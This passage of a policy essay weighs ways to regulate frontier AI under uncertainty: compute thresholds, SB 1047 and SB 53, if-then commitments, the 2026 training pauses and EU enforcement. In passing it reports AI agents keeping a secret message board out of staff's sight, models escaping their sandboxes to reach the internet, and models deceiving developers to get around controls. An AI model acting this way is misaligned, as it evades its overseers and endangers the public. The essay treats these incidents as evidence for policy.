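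Any fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that training algorithms were becoming twice as efficient every year. At that rate, a developer can match a 10^26-operation model with only 10^25 operations after about 3.3 years, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. A threshold that once covered only the leading models will then miss new models that are equally capable. Chips also get cheaper over the same years, so more companies can afford to train models that exceed the threshold but are no longer remarkable.

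Computing power is a poor proxy for some dangers from the start. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, changing a model's later training affected its persuasiveness more than using ten times as much computing power. Regulators can reasonably use a computing threshold to decide which models should be tested, but it is a bad basis for deciding which to ban.

### SB 1047 and the veto

California's SB 1047 was strictly a rule for the next generation, since probably no existing model had passed its threshold when the legislature approved it in August 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of such models to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million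 in damage from an attack on infrastructure.

Supporters of the bill pointed to future risks. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies told Governor Gavin Newsom that the most powerful models might soon give more people access to biological weapons. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern AI, also backed the bill.

Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, opposed the bill because she thought it focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrated ones such as misinformation and fake sexual images. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it because she thought it would hurt universities and open models, since a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Li's objection does not depend on whether past warnings were right.

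The companies' positions count against Jones's suspicion that they want regulation to burden smaller rivals. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, although it applied only to models costing over $100 million. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, although people sometimes cite the veto as a victory over false alarms. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI's abilities were heading.

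The first objection is sound but limited, and the biological design models that came later illustrate it well. It is uncomfortable for many of the bill's opponents, though, because a rule without a size threshold would cover far more developers. Meeting the second objection would require a forecast. Extending the trajectory of AI's abilities means making a claim about the next generation of models, with all the difficulties that Amodei's claim had.

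If the warnings behind SB 1047 had been false, the largest developers would have paid for safety plans and audits and perhaps delayed some releases. The bill's liability for actual damage would have cost them nothing, because no such damage would have occurred.

### Measured ability

Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described a different trigger in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Under what he called an if-then commitment, the developer names an ability in advance, such as guiding a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguards a model with that ability would need. It also runs tests that should detect the ability early. If the tests find it, the developer adds the safeguards or holds the model back until they are in place.

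This removes the need to predict when the ability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year and someone who thinks it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the second person thinks they will only have to run some tests. Both still have to agree that the ability would be dangerous and that the tests would detect it. In practice the tests have been ambiguous, and Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 without knowing whether the model needed them.

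A company can also weaken or drop its own commitments whenever it wants. In April 2025, OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic went further in February 2026, removing its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

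The companies made both changes because they had found that keeping a promise puts them at a disadvantage when competitors haven't made the same one, not because they had found that the feared abilities were absent. Anthropic dropped the pledge about six weeks before it withheld Mythos, so the promised response became weaker just as a model met one of the conditions.

A law could hold all the companies to the same promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed something close to this at the end of November, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarises it. Once a model reached a given level of ability, the authorities could block its training or use if its safety and security did not meet the standard for that level. If the standards were reasonable, the main effect of a false alarm would be the cost of testing. If the legislature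 set them too high, a harmless model could stay blocked until the agency revised them.

### Disclosure and incident reports

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model before releasing it, but it does not block any releases. Developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns and sets fines of up to $1 million for violations.

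In between, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Its three leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had criticized SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes. Their June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, under the motto "trust but verify". They thought policymakers could act before anyone observed harm, because simulations, tests and the history of other industries are evidence too. They pointed out that tobacco companies had known about the dangers of smoking while the public was still arguing about them.

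New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 is also a disclosure measure.

These laws depend least on predictions about the next model. If the model turns out harmless, its developer has written some documents, and the state has a record it can use to judge the next warning. But the laws do nothing directly to stop a dangerous model.

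Their definitions are also narrower than they sound. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it would have to qualify under another category. That category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A state that wants early warning needs reports of near misses, as aviation authorities do, and requiring death or injury excludes most of them.

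### How much evidence to demand

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired for some 30 governments in January 2025, called the lawmakers' problem the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may adopt a useless or unnecessary measure, but if it waits for solid evidence, a dangerous ability may arrive first, because AI systems sometimes improve quickly and unexpectedly. The report pointed to two ways to ease the dilemma: early-warning systems and rules that take effect only when new evidence appears.

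American officials chose to wait before deciding whether to restrict models with open weights. In July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on such policy, concluded that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor showed that they would never be justified. The NTIA advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

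That advice has held up well for models of GPT-4's class, though a government can't recall weights once they are published. The dispute has continued with better models. Willison (2026) describes a July 2026 letter defending open weights that Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never called for a ban, but warned that people could misuse such models for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

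In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell agree that policy should use evidence but object to requiring a high standard of proof before regulating. They argue that such a standard biases policy towards harms that are easy to measure over new or slow ones, and that AI companies produce or control much of the relevant research. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. Casper and colleagues therefore want governments to start with measures that produce evidence, such as registering models, documenting risks and giving outside researchers access.

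Their historical examples have the same flaw that Scott Alexander found in the coffee story, since they come from industries whose products turned out to be harmful. A manufacturer of something harmless would also have asked critics for proof. Their argument about who holds the evidence is stronger and doesn't depend on those examples. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' secret message board in May 2026, but outsiders didn't learn of it until August, so they couldn't have given a legislator proof in June.

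A lack of evidence that results from secrecy justifies compelling disclosure much more than halting anything, because it isn't itself a sign of danger.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown's CSET and former OpenAI board member, suggested a different way to use early evidence. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability usually spends a lot of money on it. Costs then fall, competitors catch up, and eventually somebody publishes a model with the same ability. Toner calls the time between the ability's first appearance and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. She thinks trying to stop the spread forever will fail, so society should use the buffer to prepare.

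This approach doesn't require anyone to forecast which generation will be dangerous, because it counts time from when a test first shows the ability in one company's model. Governments do have to forecast how long other developers will take to catch up, and past gaps vary a good deal. Students published a rough copy of GPT-2 after six months, while an open model competitive with GPT-4 took 16 months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that holds for hacking, Chinese developers would match April's Mythos between October 2026 and April 2027, and many of them publish their models' weights.

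Altman has come to a similar idea, saying in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that developers may have to slow down "to give ourselves enough time for society to harden" against new abilities.

However, the effect of a delay depends heavily on whether a company delays release or training. When Anthropic held Mythos back from the public but gave it to software makers, defenders could use its abilities before most attackers could. If a company delays training instead, defenders get those abilities later. Unless competitors also slow down, they release their versions on the same date as before, and defenders' head start shrinks by the length of the delay. Delaying training can still be worthwhile for a company that isn't ready to contain its next model, but it does less to help a hospital that needs to patch its computers.

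Unlike a halted training run, preparations such as patched software will keep some of their value even if the feared ability proves harmless or never spreads.

### The training pauses of 2026

The companies' pauses in 2026 had different triggers. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause training that summer. In September, OpenAI delayed training of its most powerful models after one of them got past its safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 28 September it also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

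OpenAI was reacting to things its models had done, so the argument about past warnings hardly applies. If a system has already escaped its sandbox, that is reason enough to believe it will do so again, regardless of how accurate past forecasts were.

Anthropic's delay is closer to a precaution against the next generation. It postponed pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had decided that its next models required better security and alignment than it could yet provide. Mynavi News reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than a hundred others. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause"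 and postponed training a new AI model* adds that the company fixed over 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

Beth Barnes asked for something similar in 2023, when she said companies should have to pass a safety evaluation before building a much larger model. But here Anthropic set the standard itself and will judge whether the company has met it. If the January 2027 model is harmless, the delay won't have been a false alarm, because Anthropic didn't predict that the model would be dangerous. Outsiders won't be able to call the delay a success either, unless Anthropic publishes what it was trying to achieve.

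Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that period, it will not use the model in research on making later ones more capable, though safety and security research can go ahead. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement. The waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require. UNN attributes the difference to investors and competition.

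Sceptics have some reason to doubt how much was given up. Anthropic had raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days before the announcement, and its next model was months from release anyway. The Bulgarian news site Actualno notes that both companies have kept releasing frontier models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. But Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leaders are only months apart, and by his figures it is 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China.

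### Washington and Brussels in December 2026

The American government has preferred agreements to laws. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary deal that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

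The accord's wording fits the summer's break-ins much better than it fits biological weapons or extinction, so the accord relies little on predictions. It has no penalties, but it could still have some legal effect. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) points out that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign them. A victim's lawyer might then argue that a company without an auditor had been careless.

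Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Bloomberg reported in December, citing unnamed sources, that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

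An investigation would have to settle whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested. Some lawyers think it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, regulators would avoid almost all false alarms about unreleased models, but would act only after the first harm.

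Enforcement also depends on what developers say about themselves. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, up to removing a model from the market.

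Amodei's proposals would make American rules apply earlier. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed testers could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. He wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees about the states but considers Anthropic's own idea of the highest safety standards "woefully inadequate".

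On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such a limit would be the most ambitious trigger, since regulators would have to measure a system's ability against humanity's and stop it before it exceeded the limit. Neither company's proposal was law in early December. Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, and would take control in January.
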